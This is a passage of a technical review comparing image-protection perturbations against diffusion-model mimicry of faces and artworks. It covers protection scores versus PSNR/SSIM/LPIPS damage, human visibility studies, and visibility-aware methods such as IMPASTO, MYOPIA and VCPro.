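| Average LPIPS of 0.15 | 82% | 92% |

The uniform budget seems slightly better when the average budget is 6/255, but it is clearly worse at equal LPIPS. This is because artworks with simple textures tend to be easier to protect and also show perturbations more clearly. The uniform budget therefore did more visible damage to the easier half of the artworks, which needed less perturbation, than to the harder half (average LPIPS of 0.207 versus 0.093).

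With a uniform budget, 69% of artworks pass at an average LPIPS of 0.10, 82% at 0.15 and 90% at 0.225. Depending on how protection is measured, reaching 90% takes an average budget of about 9 or 10 levels, a PSNR of 30.6 to 31.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.16 to 0.23. Under a stricter standard, which requires about 80% of the generated images to be useless, no uniform budget up to 18/255 gets 90% of artworks to pass when protection is measured by CSD.

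Protection varies greatly from one artwork to another, even when the perturbations are equally visible. When Kang and colleagues compared all artworks at an LPIPS of 0.10, the standard deviation of the CSD protection score was 0.195, only slightly less than the 0.230 at a fixed perturbation budget. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.114, so chance doesn't account for most of the variation. In one extreme case, two artworks with similar texture and LPIPS had protection scores of 0.95 and 0.02 with the same method.

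Kang and colleagues' tool, PATINA, uses a short trial run to predict how well each method and budget would protect an artwork, then selects the smallest budget predicted to be sufficient. Judged by CSD, 90% of the artworks passed, at an LPIPS of 0.110 and a PSNR of 34.9 dB. That LPIPS is about half that of a uniform budget. Part of this gain depends on using the same measure to set the budget and judge the result. When PATINA used CSD to set the budget and Kang and colleagues judged the result by image quality, 75% of the artworks passed, compared with 72% for a uniform budget.

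### Ten methods at similar damage

Park and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for faces. They tested their protective diffusion model (PDM) against nine existing methods, all with the same stated budget of 12/255, which probably allows about 6 levels. They also scaled down PDM's perturbation to make its damage similar to that of the other methods.

PDM generates the perturbation in 50 denoising steps, much as Stable Diffusion generates a picture, with the clean photo as a guide. This avoids running gradient descent for every photo. Park and colleagues first trained PDM to imitate 10,000 perturbations computed with gradient descent, then trained it further to improve the protective objective directly. PDM takes about one second per photo, compared with 4 seconds for PhotoGuard and 28 minutes for MetaCloak on the same graphics card.

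Among the methods in the table, CAAT targets the layers that link the picture to the text, RID is a network that produces a perturbation in a single step, and SDS is a faster relative of Mist. Lower FSS and CSD values mean stronger protection.

| Method | PSNR, faces | LPIPS, faces | FSS, faces | LPIPS, artworks | CSD, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.443 | – | 0.379 |
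| PDM, full strength | 33.6 dB | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| PDM, scaled down | 35.1 dB | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.207 |
| PhotoGuard | 34.6 dB | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 34.7 dB | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| ACE | 35.5 dB | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.107 | 0.329 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 34.8 dB | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| MetaCloak | 34.6 dB | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.165 | 0.330 |
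| AdvDM | 35.2 dB | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.359 |
| CAAT | 34.9 dB | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.142 | 0.351 |
| RID | 34.9 dB | 0.219 | 0.362 | 0.164 | 0.374 |
| SDS | 35.6 dB | 0.174 | 0.498 | 0.094 | 0.293 |

On faces, PhotoGuard, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM, CAAT and RID damage photos by nearly the same measured amount, with LPIPS between 0.219 and 0.226 and PSNR values within 0.6 dB of each other. But their FSS ranges from 0.151 to 0.362. The most protective method lowers the unprotected score by about two thirds, and the least protective by less than a fifth.

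At full strength, PDM damages photos more and protects them better, but for faces, the extra damage alone doesn't explain the better protection. The scaled-down version has a lower LPIPS and a higher PSNR than PhotoGuard, and its FSS is 44% lower. SDS is the only existing method with a lower LPIPS than the scaled-down PDM, and it gave no protection by FSS. SDS, ACE and AdvDM all do slightly less damage by PSNR, but their FSS is at least twice as high.

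The match is less exact for artworks, where PhotoGuard, Mist, ACE and SDS have a lower LPIPS than the scaled-down PDM. Going from full to reduced strength lowers PDM's LPIPS by 0.041 and raises its CSD by 0.051. If that trend continued down to PhotoGuard's LPIPS of 0.115, PDM's CSD would be about 0.22, still better than PhotoGuard's 0.254. This extrapolates from two points, so a third test at lower strength would be better evidence.

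### Why a larger budget can buy almost nothing

How much protection a method provides at a given perturbation budget depends on the objective used to compute the perturbation. Park and colleagues show this with two objectives that use the same target image and gradient descent procedure but differ in one term.

Both work with the denoising residual, the difference between the noise that the model predicts and the noise that the program actually added:

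$$r=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon$$

The denoising loss is the average squared length of $r$. Let $r_p$ be the residual for the protected photo and $r_t$ the residual for the target image, averaged over many timesteps and noise draws. The first objective, exact matching, tries to make the two residuals equal by minimizing

$$\lVert r_p-r_t\rVert_2^2=\lVert r_p\rVert_2^2-2\langle r_p,r_t\rangle+\lVert r_t\rVert_2^2$$

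The last term is constant. The middle term pushes the photo's residual in the direction of the target's, as intended. But the first term is the denoising loss for the protected photo, so minimizing it makes the photo easier for the model to denoise, which is part of what the stranger's training would otherwise have to do.

The other objective, which Park and colleagues call target residual projection, leaves out the first term and maximizes only the part of $r_p$ that points along $r_t$:

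$$\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert_2}$$

Suppose a residual had only two components, with $r_t=(10,0)$ and $r_p=(3,40)$. Under exact matching, lowering the 40 to 39 reduces the error by 79, whereas raising the 3 to 4 reduces it by only 13, so the program would mostly shrink the residual. Under projection, lowering the 40 has no benefit, so the program uses the whole budget to raise the 3.

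Park and colleagues tested both objectives on ten people at five budgets. Without protection, the average residual length was 40.5 and FSS was 0.406.

| Budget | Matching: residual length | Matching: FSS | Projection: residual length | Projection: FSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.6 | 0.434 | 43.0 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 36.9 | 0.464 | 46.0 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 34.5 | 0.457 | 49.8 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 33.2 | 0.360 | 52.1 | 0.069 |
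| 16/255 | 32.5 | 0.316 | 53.7 | 0.035 |

With exact matching, the residual shrinks as the budget grows, as the formula predicts. Up to 8/255, the generated faces resemble the real person slightly more than without protection, though differences this small may be due to chance with only ten people. Even at 16/255, the score is still more than three quarters of what it is without protection.

With projection, FSS falls with each increase in the budget. A budget of 2/255 has no effect, and over half of the total improvement comes between 4/255 and 8/255. Projection at 8/255 protects far better than exact matching at 16/255. The pattern is similar but weaker on artworks, where CSD falls from 0.414 without protection to 0.133 with projection at 16/255, and to 0.273 with exact matching.

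A long residual is not enough for strong protection. In a further test at 12/255, Park and colleagues maximized only the residual's length, as AdvDM does. This gave the longest residual, 57.4, but an FSS of 0.346. They also tried projection onto the direction that ACE uses, which comes from the target image's latent instead of its residual. The residual grew to 51.4, about as long as with their own objective, but FSS was 0.247, compared with 0.069 for their objective.

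The need for a shared direction fits Zheng and colleagues' hypothesis that the model learns to correct for the perturbation's error. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the target's residual works so much better than its latent, since both give every photo the same direction.

Park and colleagues do not report PSNR or LPIPS for the individual budgets in this test, so it shows how protection changes with the budget but not directly how it changes with visible damage. If 16/255 means about 8 levels here, as their other results suggest, PSNR at the largest budget would be at least 30.1 dB.

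### What 35 dB buys

In several tests on faces, the protected photos had a PSNR of about 35 dB and an LPIPS of about 0.2, so these tests show how much protection this amount of damage can provide. The last column gives the share of the unprotected FSS that remained after protection.

| Test | Photos | PSNR | LPIPS | FSS left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth | VGGFace2 | 34.6 dB | 0.21 | 21% |
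| Park and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth | CelebA-HQ | 34.8 dB | 0.22 | 70% |
| Park and colleagues, PhotoGuard | CelebA-HQ | 34.6 dB | 0.23 | 34% |
| Park and colleagues, PDM scaled down | CelebA-HQ | 35.1 dB | 0.19 | 19% |

At this level of damage, protection removed between 30% and 81% of the score. The conditions favoured the defender, because the stranger had access only to protected photos, did not process them, and fine-tuned the same base model that the defender had used to compute the perturbation.

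Results from different papers can't be plotted on one curve, as the two results for Anti-DreamBooth show. The method and the measured damage are nearly the same in both, but 21% of the score remains in Le and colleagues' test and 70% in Park and colleagues', which used different people and a different fine-tuning setup. When Park and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard under the same conditions, PhotoGuard protected better, with an FSS less than half of Anti-DreamBooth's. Comparing their PhotoGuard result with Le and colleagues' Anti-DreamBooth result would suggest the opposite.

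Measurements of damage are more consistent between papers, at least for the same method and similar photos. For the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2, Le and colleagues measured 38.4 dB and an LPIPS of 0.12 at a budget of 0.03, and Ye and colleagues measured 38.4 dB and 0.121 at 4/255. These budgets are almost equal if 0.03 refers to pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes it about 3.8/255.

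Stated budgets can't replace such measurements. Kang and colleagues, who use pixel values from 0 to 1, measured a PSNR of 30.6 dB with a uniform budget of 9.7/255. In Park and colleagues' test, existing methods had a PSNR of about 35 dB at 12/255. The larger stated budget did less damage, even though three researchers worked on both papers.

A fair set of curves for faces would need to test several methods at several budgets, using the same people and fine-tuning, and measure both damage and identity. Ye and colleagues test several methods at several budgets but don't measure identity. Park and colleagues measure identity but test the nine existing methods at only one budget. Kang and colleagues come closest, with six methods at nine budgets, but they test artworks instead of faces.

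## Can people see the changes?

Software computes PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS from two image files, so these scores don't show whether a person would notice the perturbation. The word "visibility" can refer to such a score rather than to what people see. For example, Park and colleagues weakened their perturbation to match the visibility of other methods, and measured visibility with LPIPS.

Viewer studies can test whether people can pick out the protected image when they see it beside the original, whether they notice anything when they see it alone, as visitors to a website would, and whether they find the changes acceptable. An artist might spot a perturbation at once and still be willing to post the picture, or might reject one that strangers would never notice.

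### With the original alongside

Xu and colleagues used face photos to check that people can't see the perturbations from HAAD, their method that attacks the middle layers of the denoiser. For each of three budgets, they chose 30 photos of ten people from CelebA-HQ. They showed 26 volunteers each photo next to its protected version and asked, "Which image is perturbed?" Volunteers could choose the first image, the second, or "both images are the same". This gave 780 answers per budget.

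The last two columns of the table give estimates of how often the volunteers actually saw the change. The two estimates are based on different assumptions about how volunteers answered when they saw no difference.

| Budget | Correct answers | Change seen, if people otherwise answered "same" | Change seen, if people otherwise chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 35% | 2.5% |
| 8/255 | 61% | 61% | 41% |
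| 16/255 | 88% | 88% | 82% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the photos are indistinguishable at 4/255, because the volunteers' score of 35% is close to the 33% expected from choosing at random among three answers. But volunteers who saw no difference and answered "same" each time would have scored 0%, because every pair contained a protected photo. The 35% could therefore mean that the volunteers saw almost nothing and guessed, or that they spotted the change in about a third of the pairs.

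The wrong answers could help show whether volunteers guessed when they were unsure or answered "same". Guessing would have led them to pick the clean photo about as often as the protected one, while volunteers who answered "same" would rarely have picked the clean photo. But Xu and colleagues report a single error rate that combines "same" answers with picks of the clean photo. They also don't mention showing volunteers pairs of identical photos, which would have shown how often people report a difference that isn't there.

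As further evidence, they give Z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 for the three budgets, and interpret the negative score at 4/255 as confirmation that viewers couldn't tell the photos apart. The scores add little information because they almost exactly match the percentages of correct answers converted to positions on a bell curve. Zero on this scale corresponds to 50% correct, so a negative score only means that fewer than half of the answers were correct.

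The number of answers is less of a problem. If all 780 were independent, the margin of error around 35% would be about 3 percentage points. The true margin is probably larger, because the answers come from only 26 people and 30 photos. More volunteers would narrow it, but they wouldn't show what score to expect from someone who can't see the changes. The photos also show only ten people, which limits the range of skin tones, lighting and backgrounds.

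It is also unclear how much the photos had changed. A budget of 4/255 can mean 4 levels or 2, depending on the pixel scale. In another test, Xu and colleagues report a PSNR of 59.95 dB and an SSIM of 0.986 for photos protected with HAAD-KV, a variant of HAAD. The PSNR is probably wrong. It corresponds to a root mean square change of only a quarter of a level, which would lower SSIM by much less than 0.014, and it is far above the 38 to 42 dB that Ye and colleagues measured for eight other methods at 4/255.

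The results at the two larger budgets are easier to interpret. Volunteers saw most of the perturbations at 16/255 under either assumption in the table, and they saw a substantial share at 8/255, although Xu and colleagues say readers can see perturbations above 8/255 by zooming in.

The smallest budget also gave limited protection. With HAAD-KV at 4/255, a model fine-tuned with LoRA and DreamBooth still reached about two thirds of the FSS it reached with unprotected photos. FSS combines face detection and face similarity. At 8/255, the score was still about half the unprotected level, even though many viewers can find a change of that size in a side-by-side comparison.

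### Without the original

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a larger survey from research on classifiers, the networks that sort images into categories. In it, 330 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, judged photos of birds one at a time. The photos were 224 by 224 pixels, and some contained perturbations meant to fool a classifier.

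The participants first saw two examples, each pairing a clean photo with a perturbed one. The perturbation was strong in one example and slight in the other. They then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten photos, each shown clean and with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants did poorly at the two smallest budgets, but identified more than half of the perturbed images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

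These rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people call perturbed. If participants call 80% of perturbed images and 10% of clean ones perturbed, they can see the difference well. If the false-alarm rate is 60% instead, the 80% mostly reflects a tendency to call any image perturbed. The paper plots the rate for clean images but discusses only the rates for perturbed ones.

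At 8/255, these participants identified more of the altered images than Xu and colleagues' volunteers did, even though they didn't have the original next to each image. This may be because they had seen examples of what to look for, could compare the five versions of each photo from memory, and had no "same" option to choose when unsure. Differences in the perturbations may also have contributed, since those in the bird study targeted classifiers and the same stated budget may have allowed twice the change. The bird study shows that people can learn to spot changes of this size, but its percentages don't apply to protected portraits.

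Participants in both studies were told to look for a perturbation. Someone scrolling through a friend's photos has no such instruction and might mistake faint grain for compression or the effect of a cheap camera. Casual viewers therefore probably notice the changes less often, though neither study measured this.

### Would artists post the protected version?

The best-known figure on visibility comes from Glaze, the tool that hides an artist's style. Shan and colleagues state that 92% of surveyed artists found the perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. This figure is based on a question about whether artists would post the protected version of an artwork on their personal website in place of the original. Each of the 1,156 artists saw three randomly chosen pairs of original and protected artworks.

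| Glaze setting (target LPIPS) | Artists willing or very willing to post |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | more than 92% |
| 0.2 | about 33% |

Artists count as willing whether they see no change or see one but tolerate it. Shan and colleagues describe perturbations at the 0.2 setting as clearly visible, yet about a third of the artists would still post the picture, so some do tolerate visible changes. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% said they already posted their work with watermarks or at reduced resolution, which can damage a picture more than Glaze does.

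The artists also had strong reasons to accept some damage. Professional artists who worked with the research team passed the survey to their networks, including the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild. Of the respondents, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce job security for some artists. People who feel less threatened might accept less damage. Artists may also be stricter about their own pictures than about the random examples in the survey.

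In the survey, raising the setting from 0.05 to 0.2 made the damage obvious and reduced the share of artists willing to tolerate it by about 60 percentage points. In a related test, artists looked at images from models trained on protected art and rated how well the protection had worked. The same increase raised the share who called it successful only from 93.3% to 96.1%. Shan and colleagues chose 0.05 for their other experiments because most artists were willing to tolerate the damage at that setting.

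The average also hides differences between pictures. Glaze's website says that a protected artwork "appears unchanged to human eyes", but it also lists as a limitation that changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. It says version 2.0 improved this considerably. The survey predates that version, and its published results don't separate flat illustrations from textured paintings.

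Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, describes the same compromise in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. According to the article, the changes are sometimes noticeable, especially to the artist who made the work. Zakuga says "It's not my favorite thing" but calls it a "necessary sacrifice". Zakuga runs each picture through both Glaze and Nightshade, a related tool that aims to corrupt image generators' training, so the visible changes may not come from Glaze alone.

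People who post photos of their own face may be less tolerant of visible changes than artists, since grain on skin can look like a blemish. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*, call budgets of 11/255 and 17/255 generally unacceptable to the owners of face photos, but they give no survey to support this. Xu and colleagues showed volunteers face photos but didn't ask whether they would post them. Shan and colleagues asked about posting, but only for artworks.

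### Which version looks better?

In another kind of test, viewers compare two protected versions of the same image. To evaluate their add-on IMPASTO, Ahn and colleagues showed 60 participants an original artwork and two protected versions, one with IMPASTO and one without, and asked which protected version had better quality. Each participant answered eight questions about PhotoGuard and nine about AdvDM, including some that compared generated images instead. Ahn and colleagues report that the votes confirmed the benefit of IMPASTO.

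Such a vote can show that one perturbation is less objectionable than another, but not that people would fail to notice it, because one version can win even if both have obvious grain. Ahn and colleagues themselves describe IMPASTO's traces as nearly invisible unless someone examines the picture closely.

Some user studies don't show participants any protected images. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025) asked 90 people to judge pictures generated by models that had trained on clean or protected art. Visible artefacts were the most common reason for rejecting a picture. Artefacts in pictures that someone else generates benefit the artist, so this result isn't evidence that the protection visibly damages the artist's own work.

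### Why skin, sky and cartoons show more

Models of human vision can help explain why the same perturbation is visible in one part of a picture and invisible in another. They use each pixel's surroundings to estimate its just noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer would notice. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) uses such a model to hide watermarks, and Ahn and colleagues use several to decide where a perturbation should be stronger.

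One factor is brightness. People notice small changes most easily in midtones and least easily in very dark areas. Ahn and colleagues use a formula by Chou and Li, who developed it for image compression. For a background brightness $B$ between 0 and 255, it gives a threshold of

$$T(B)=\begin{cases}17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right)+3 & \text{if } B\le127\\[4pt] \dfrac{3}{128}(B-127)+3 & \text{if } B>127\end{cases}$$

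The table applies the formula to a few brightness values, with examples of where they might occur.

| Background brightness | Possible example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black night sky | 20 levels |
| 20 | Black hair | 13 levels |
| 50 | Deep shadow | 9 levels |
| 127 | Skin in moderate light | 3 levels |
| 200 | Pale daytime sky | 5 levels |
| 255 | White paper | 6 levels |

If a perturbation changes the brightness by 4 levels, the formula predicts that people can see it in the midtones but not in black hair. At 8 levels, it also exceeds the threshold in the pale sky and on white paper. Because a budget limits red, green and blue separately, the brightness may change by less than the full budget. The thresholds are averages for a particular task, so a trained viewer with a good monitor may see smaller changes.

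Another factor is contrast masking. A busy pattern makes it harder to see a second pattern on top of it, so grain that stands out on a plain wall can disappear in foliage. Ahn and colleagues first measure the local contrast $C$, based on how sharply brightness changes around a pixel in four directions. They then estimate how much change the existing pattern can hide:

$$M(C)=0.115\cdot\frac{16\,C^{2.4}}{C^2+26^2}$$

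A contrast of 5 hides a change of only 0.1 levels, a contrast of 20 hides 2.3, and a contrast of 50 hides 6.9. Masking therefore hides almost nothing in smooth areas, where contrast is low.

Changes are easier to see on skin because, in a well-lit portrait, much of it is smooth and in or near the midtones, and people look closely at faces. Hair, beards and knitted clothes can hide more. A clear daytime sky is as smooth as skin and often covers a larger area, so even a faint pattern has room to repeat. The same is true of out-of-focus backgrounds, which are common in portraits.

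Changes are even harder to hide in cartoons, which often consist of flat colour with no natural grain. The strong contrast of their black outlines hides changes only close to the lines, not in the middle of a cheek. Ahn and colleagues found noticeable artefacts in cartoon faces protected with PhotoGuard and AdvDM, and warn that these could spoil a reader's immersion in the story. An oil painting with visible brushwork can carry a stronger perturbation before people notice it.

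These models predict visibility from the picture alone, with little information about the pattern that a protection method adds. Ahn and colleagues note that people's sensitivity also varies with the type of distortion. Coarse blotches and fine grain of the same strength can look very different, and the difference depends on how large the picture appears.

### Distance, zoom and screen size

The eye can't resolve very fine detail. Vision scientists describe this with a contrast sensitivity function, which relates sensitivity to the number of pairs of light and dark stripes in one degree of the field of view, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. In the version that Ahn and colleagues use, sensitivity is highest up to about 8 pairs per degree, then falls steeply.

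One example is a perturbation that alternates between lighter and darker columns, each one pixel wide. The photo is 512 pixels wide, and the monitor has 0.277 mm pixels, typical of a 24-inch full HD screen. The table's last column gives the sensitivity as a share of its maximum.

| How someone views the photo | Stripe pairs per degree | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Actual size from 60 cm | 19 | 56% |
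| Enlarged to twice the width, from 60 cm | 9.5 | 98% |
| Actual size from 120 cm | 38 | 8% |

Zooming in makes the pattern almost as visible as it can be, and doubling the viewing distance nearly hides it. This calculation is for software that keeps the pixels sharp when enlarging; smoothing would soften the pattern. The fine checkerboard in *Understanding SSIM* can also look plain grey from a distance.

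Stepping back does less to hide coarser patterns. If each stripe is 8 pixels wide, a viewer sees 2.4 pairs of stripes per degree from 60 cm and 4.7 from 120 cm, and both values are in the range where the eye is most sensitive. Real perturbations usually mix fine and coarse patterns, so stepping back can remove the grain from a face but leave blotches or a faint grid.

Small screens don't always hide the perturbation either. If the same photo fills a phone screen 6.5 cm wide and the viewer holds it 30 cm away, there are 21 pairs per degree, about the same as on the monitor at actual size. A much larger photo would show less grain, because shrinking it to fit the screen averages some of the grain out, but the viewer can still zoom in on the face.

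A description of a visibility test should therefore include the screen, the picture size, the viewing distance and whether people could zoom. Xu and colleagues report none of these. Nasyrov and colleagues accepted only participants on desktop or laptop computers to keep viewing conditions consistent, which reduced their sample from 143 to 90 people, but the participants' monitors could still have been very different.

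The owner of a protected photo can view it at the size most people will see it to check what casual visitors are likely to notice. Zooming in on the smoothest part of the face then shows what a careful viewer could find.

### Do the scores predict what people see?

When one method is applied to the same photos at different strengths, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS probably rank the results correctly by visibility. A larger budget worsens all three scores, and Xu and colleagues' volunteers found larger perturbations more often. This is an easy test of the metrics, though, because the budget alone would give the same ranking.

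PSNR is least useful for comparing different pictures or different parts of a picture, because it ignores brightness and masking, which are central to the vision models. *Weighted Fuzzy-Based PSNR for Watermarking* (2021) notes that PSNR has sometimes failed to match people's opinions, and proposes giving more weight to areas where viewers are likely to notice damage.

SSIM takes masking into account, but it is so sensitive near black that it can rate an invisible change as worse than a visible one. Suppose a perturbation raises a small patch by 4 levels. According to Chou and Li's formula, people can see this against a midtone, where the threshold is 3 levels, but not against black, where it is 20. However, SSIM is above 0.999 for the midtone patch and only 0.29 for the black one. PSNR is 36.1 dB for both.

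LPIPS has the best record on ordinary distortions, but there is little evidence on how visible the changes to a protected image are at a given value. As a rough guide, artists in the Glaze survey accepted most pictures at a target LPIPS of 0.05, and Shan and colleagues considered the changes at 0.2 clearly visible. People therefore probably notice some changes below 0.5, the visibility threshold that Ghazanfari and colleagues cite.

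If the same reference point applied to photos, the damage would be visible in many published results. The face photos in several tests had an LPIPS of about 0.2, and the eight methods that Ye and colleagues compared reached 0.39 to 0.46 at 16/255. The comparison is approximate, because the values may come from different versions of LPIPS, and Glaze adds a different pattern to a different kind of picture. At 16/255, it agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that volunteers spotted most of the altered faces.

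Ahn and colleagues' viewer vote provides some support for DISTS, a metric that compares texture and structure. Adding IMPASTO to PhotoGuard and AdvDM improved their DISTS scores, and viewers also preferred the versions with IMPASTO. But the vote only compared versions of a method with and without IMPASTO, so it doesn't show whether DISTS can rank unrelated methods.

None of these studies compares people's answers with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores for the same protected images, so readers can't use the results to estimate from a score how likely someone is to notice the change. What small score differences between methods mean for visibility is especially uncertain. In Park and colleagues' comparison, AdvDM and PhotoGuard had nearly the same LPIPS on faces, and no viewer test here shows which method's changes people would find more noticeable.

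## Can the changes be hidden where people are less likely to notice them?

A change that stands out on a cheek can be hard to notice in hair, so a protection method could put its larger changes in textured areas like hair. Several methods try this, and their protected photos score better on PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Weakening a perturbation also improves these scores, so better scores alone don't show that hiding works. A fair test compares the hidden perturbation with an ordinary one at the same level of protection.

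### Strength that follows a visibility map

IMPASTO, the add-on by Ahn and colleagues, first estimates how noticeable a change would be at each pixel. It computes five maps, based on brightness, local contrast, the eye's sensitivity to fine detail, and two measures of how varied the surrounding pixels are. It combines these into one map $M$, which runs from 0 (hard to notice) to 1 (easy to notice), with a blend adjusted for each picture. While computing the perturbation $\delta$, it adds a penalty for the largest value of $|M_i\delta_i|$. A change of 8 levels therefore counts as 7.2 where the map is 0.9 and as 1.6 where it is 0.2.

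To test whether the vision model matters, Ahn and colleagues also tried a map of random values. The table shows the results for PhotoGuard on paintings, without IMPASTO's other components. Lower DISTS means less damage, and higher FID means stronger protection.

| Version of PhotoGuard | DISTS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.212 | 299 |
| Reduced strength | 0.181 | 278 |
| Penalty with a random map | 0.170 | 278 |
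| Penalty with the visibility map | 0.171 | 287 |

The random map's images were just as clean as the visibility map's according to DISTS, but the visibility map gave stronger protection. Ahn and colleagues suggest this is because the visibility map leaves larger changes in textured areas, which may be important for learning a style. People might still find the visibility map's images cleaner, since DISTS doesn't use the same model of vision as the map. Showing viewers both versions would settle this.

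IMPASTO also adjusts the strength of the perturbation to how hard each part of a picture is to protect. It adds a little noise to the clean and protected images, lets the diffusion model remove it, and uses LPIPS to compare the results. Ahn and colleagues justify this step inconsistently, first saying that a large remaining difference means the area is easy to protect, then that the area needs more protection. The step has little effect, lowering DISTS from 0.159 to 0.157 and raising FID from 279 to 281.

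The full IMPASTO add-on helps less on faces than on cartoons. When added to PhotoGuard, at about equal FID, it lowered DISTS from 0.249 to 0.206 on cartoons, but only from 0.270 to 0.255 on the faces in VGGFace2. Two other quality measures showed no improvement on VGGFace2. FID doesn't measure whose face appears, so these tests don't show whether IMPASTO preserves protection of a person's identity.

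*MYOPIA* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a method for face photos, combines a visibility map with a perturbation that makes a photo easier for the model to denoise, whereas most methods make it harder. The idea is that the model can then reach a low training loss by learning the perturbation, so learning the face would lower the loss only a little further. This is risky, because in Park and colleagues' tests an objective that made photos easier to denoise protected them poorly.

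For each pixel, MYOPIA estimates how much change the brightness can hide ($A$) and how much the texture can hide ($S$), and combines them:

$$J=A+S-0.3\min(A,S)$$

The subtraction accounts for overlap between the two effects. Where $J$ is at least 0.25, the perturbation keeps its full strength. Elsewhere, the program multiplies it by $J$, so it is weakest in smooth midtones. A separate weight controls the overall strength. Wu and colleagues varied this weight on VGGFace2 and generated images with the prompt "a DSLR portrait of sks person".

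| Weight | SSIM | LPIPS | ISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.431 | 0.21 |
| 0.995 | 0.77 | 0.148 | 0.29 |
| 0.985 (default) | 0.88 | 0.059 | 0.30 |
| 0.975 | 0.92 | 0.037 | 0.39 |

Lowering the weight from 0.995 to 0.985 cuts LPIPS by 60% and barely reduces protection. Lowering it further to 0.975 removes about half of the remaining protection. According to the published formula, the program multiplies the perturbation by this weight, but a single multiplication by 0.985 would shrink it by only 1.5%. The program therefore probably applies the weight at every step, so that its effect builds up.

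At the default setting, MYOPIA protected photos about as well as Anti-DreamBooth in these tests and changed them less, as measured by LPIPS. ISM was 0.30 with MYOPIA and 0.28 with Anti-DreamBooth, and LPIPS was 0.059 and 0.139, respectively. On CelebA-HQ, ISM fell from 0.41 to 0.32 with MYOPIA and to 0.33 with Anti-DreamBooth, and LPIPS was 0.077 and 0.115.

IMPASTO and MYOPIA start from maps of the clean photo, but a perturbation's visibility also depends on its own pattern. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* makes this objection and proposes an alternative, FastProtect. FastProtect first adds a perturbation at full strength and uses LPIPS to map where the result differs most from the clean photo. It then weakens the perturbation in those places, to about 43% of full strength in the most noticeable tenth of the picture, and slightly strengthens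 it where it is least noticeable.

FastProtect selects a stored perturbation for each photo instead of computing a new one. This takes about 0.04 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 7 seconds for PhotoGuard. The selection takes the photo's texture into account. Each stored perturbation pulls photos towards a patterned target image, and *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* found that targets with few repetitions work better for smooth pictures and busier targets for detailed ones. On faces, for example, FID (higher means stronger protection) was 328 with the plainest target and 271 with the busiest.

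With the same budget of 8 levels, FastProtect looks far cleaner on faces than PhotoGuard, with a DISTS of 0.149 compared with 0.258. But it also protected the photos less, with an FID of 309 compared with 371. When PhotoGuard's strength was lowered until its FID was also 309, its DISTS fell to 0.189, so nearly two thirds of FastProtect's apparent advantage came from weaker protection. Mist was even closer to FastProtect, with a DISTS of 0.154 at an FID of 308. On paintings, PhotoGuard was slightly cleaner than FastProtect.

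### Concentrating on the face

A photo's owner usually wants to protect the person and not the wall behind them. VCPro, by Mi and colleagues, lets the owner mark the important region, with the help of software that finds the outlines of objects. If $r$ is the denoising residual (the model's error in predicting the noise) and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, the program tries to increase

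$$L_m=\lVert r\odot m\rVert_2^2-\lVert r\odot(1-m)\rVert_2^2$$

Using a mask in the objective makes the face harder to denoise and the background easier. The mask doesn't restrict which pixels are perturbed, so pixels outside the masked region can still change.

Most methods look for the strongest protection within a budget. VCPro instead looks for a small perturbation that still protects well enough, by minimizing

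$$0.1\,D(x,x')-L_m$$

Here $D$ is the squared difference between the clean and protected photos after both are blurred by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels. Raising all four pixels in a block by 4 levels is therefore penalized in full, but raising two and lowering the other two by 4 levels is not penalized at all. This pushes the perturbation towards very fine patterns, which people notice less at a normal viewing distance but can see when they zoom in.

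At a budget of 8/255, the average PSNR on CelebA-HQ was 39.3 dB for VCPro and 33.7 dB for the simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth. The difference was smaller on VGGFace2 (35.3 and 32.4 dB). Mi and colleagues added VCPro's two components to Anti-DreamBooth separately, which shows where the improvement comes from. LIQE rates the generated image from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), and CLIP-FACE rates the quality of the face, so lower values on both mean stronger protection.

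| Version, on VGGFace2 | PSNR | LIQE | CLIP-FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 3.95 | 0.38 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 32.4 dB | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| With the marked region | 32.9 dB | 1.53 | 0.18 |
| With the penalty on coarse changes | 35.0 dB | 2.16 | 0.30 |
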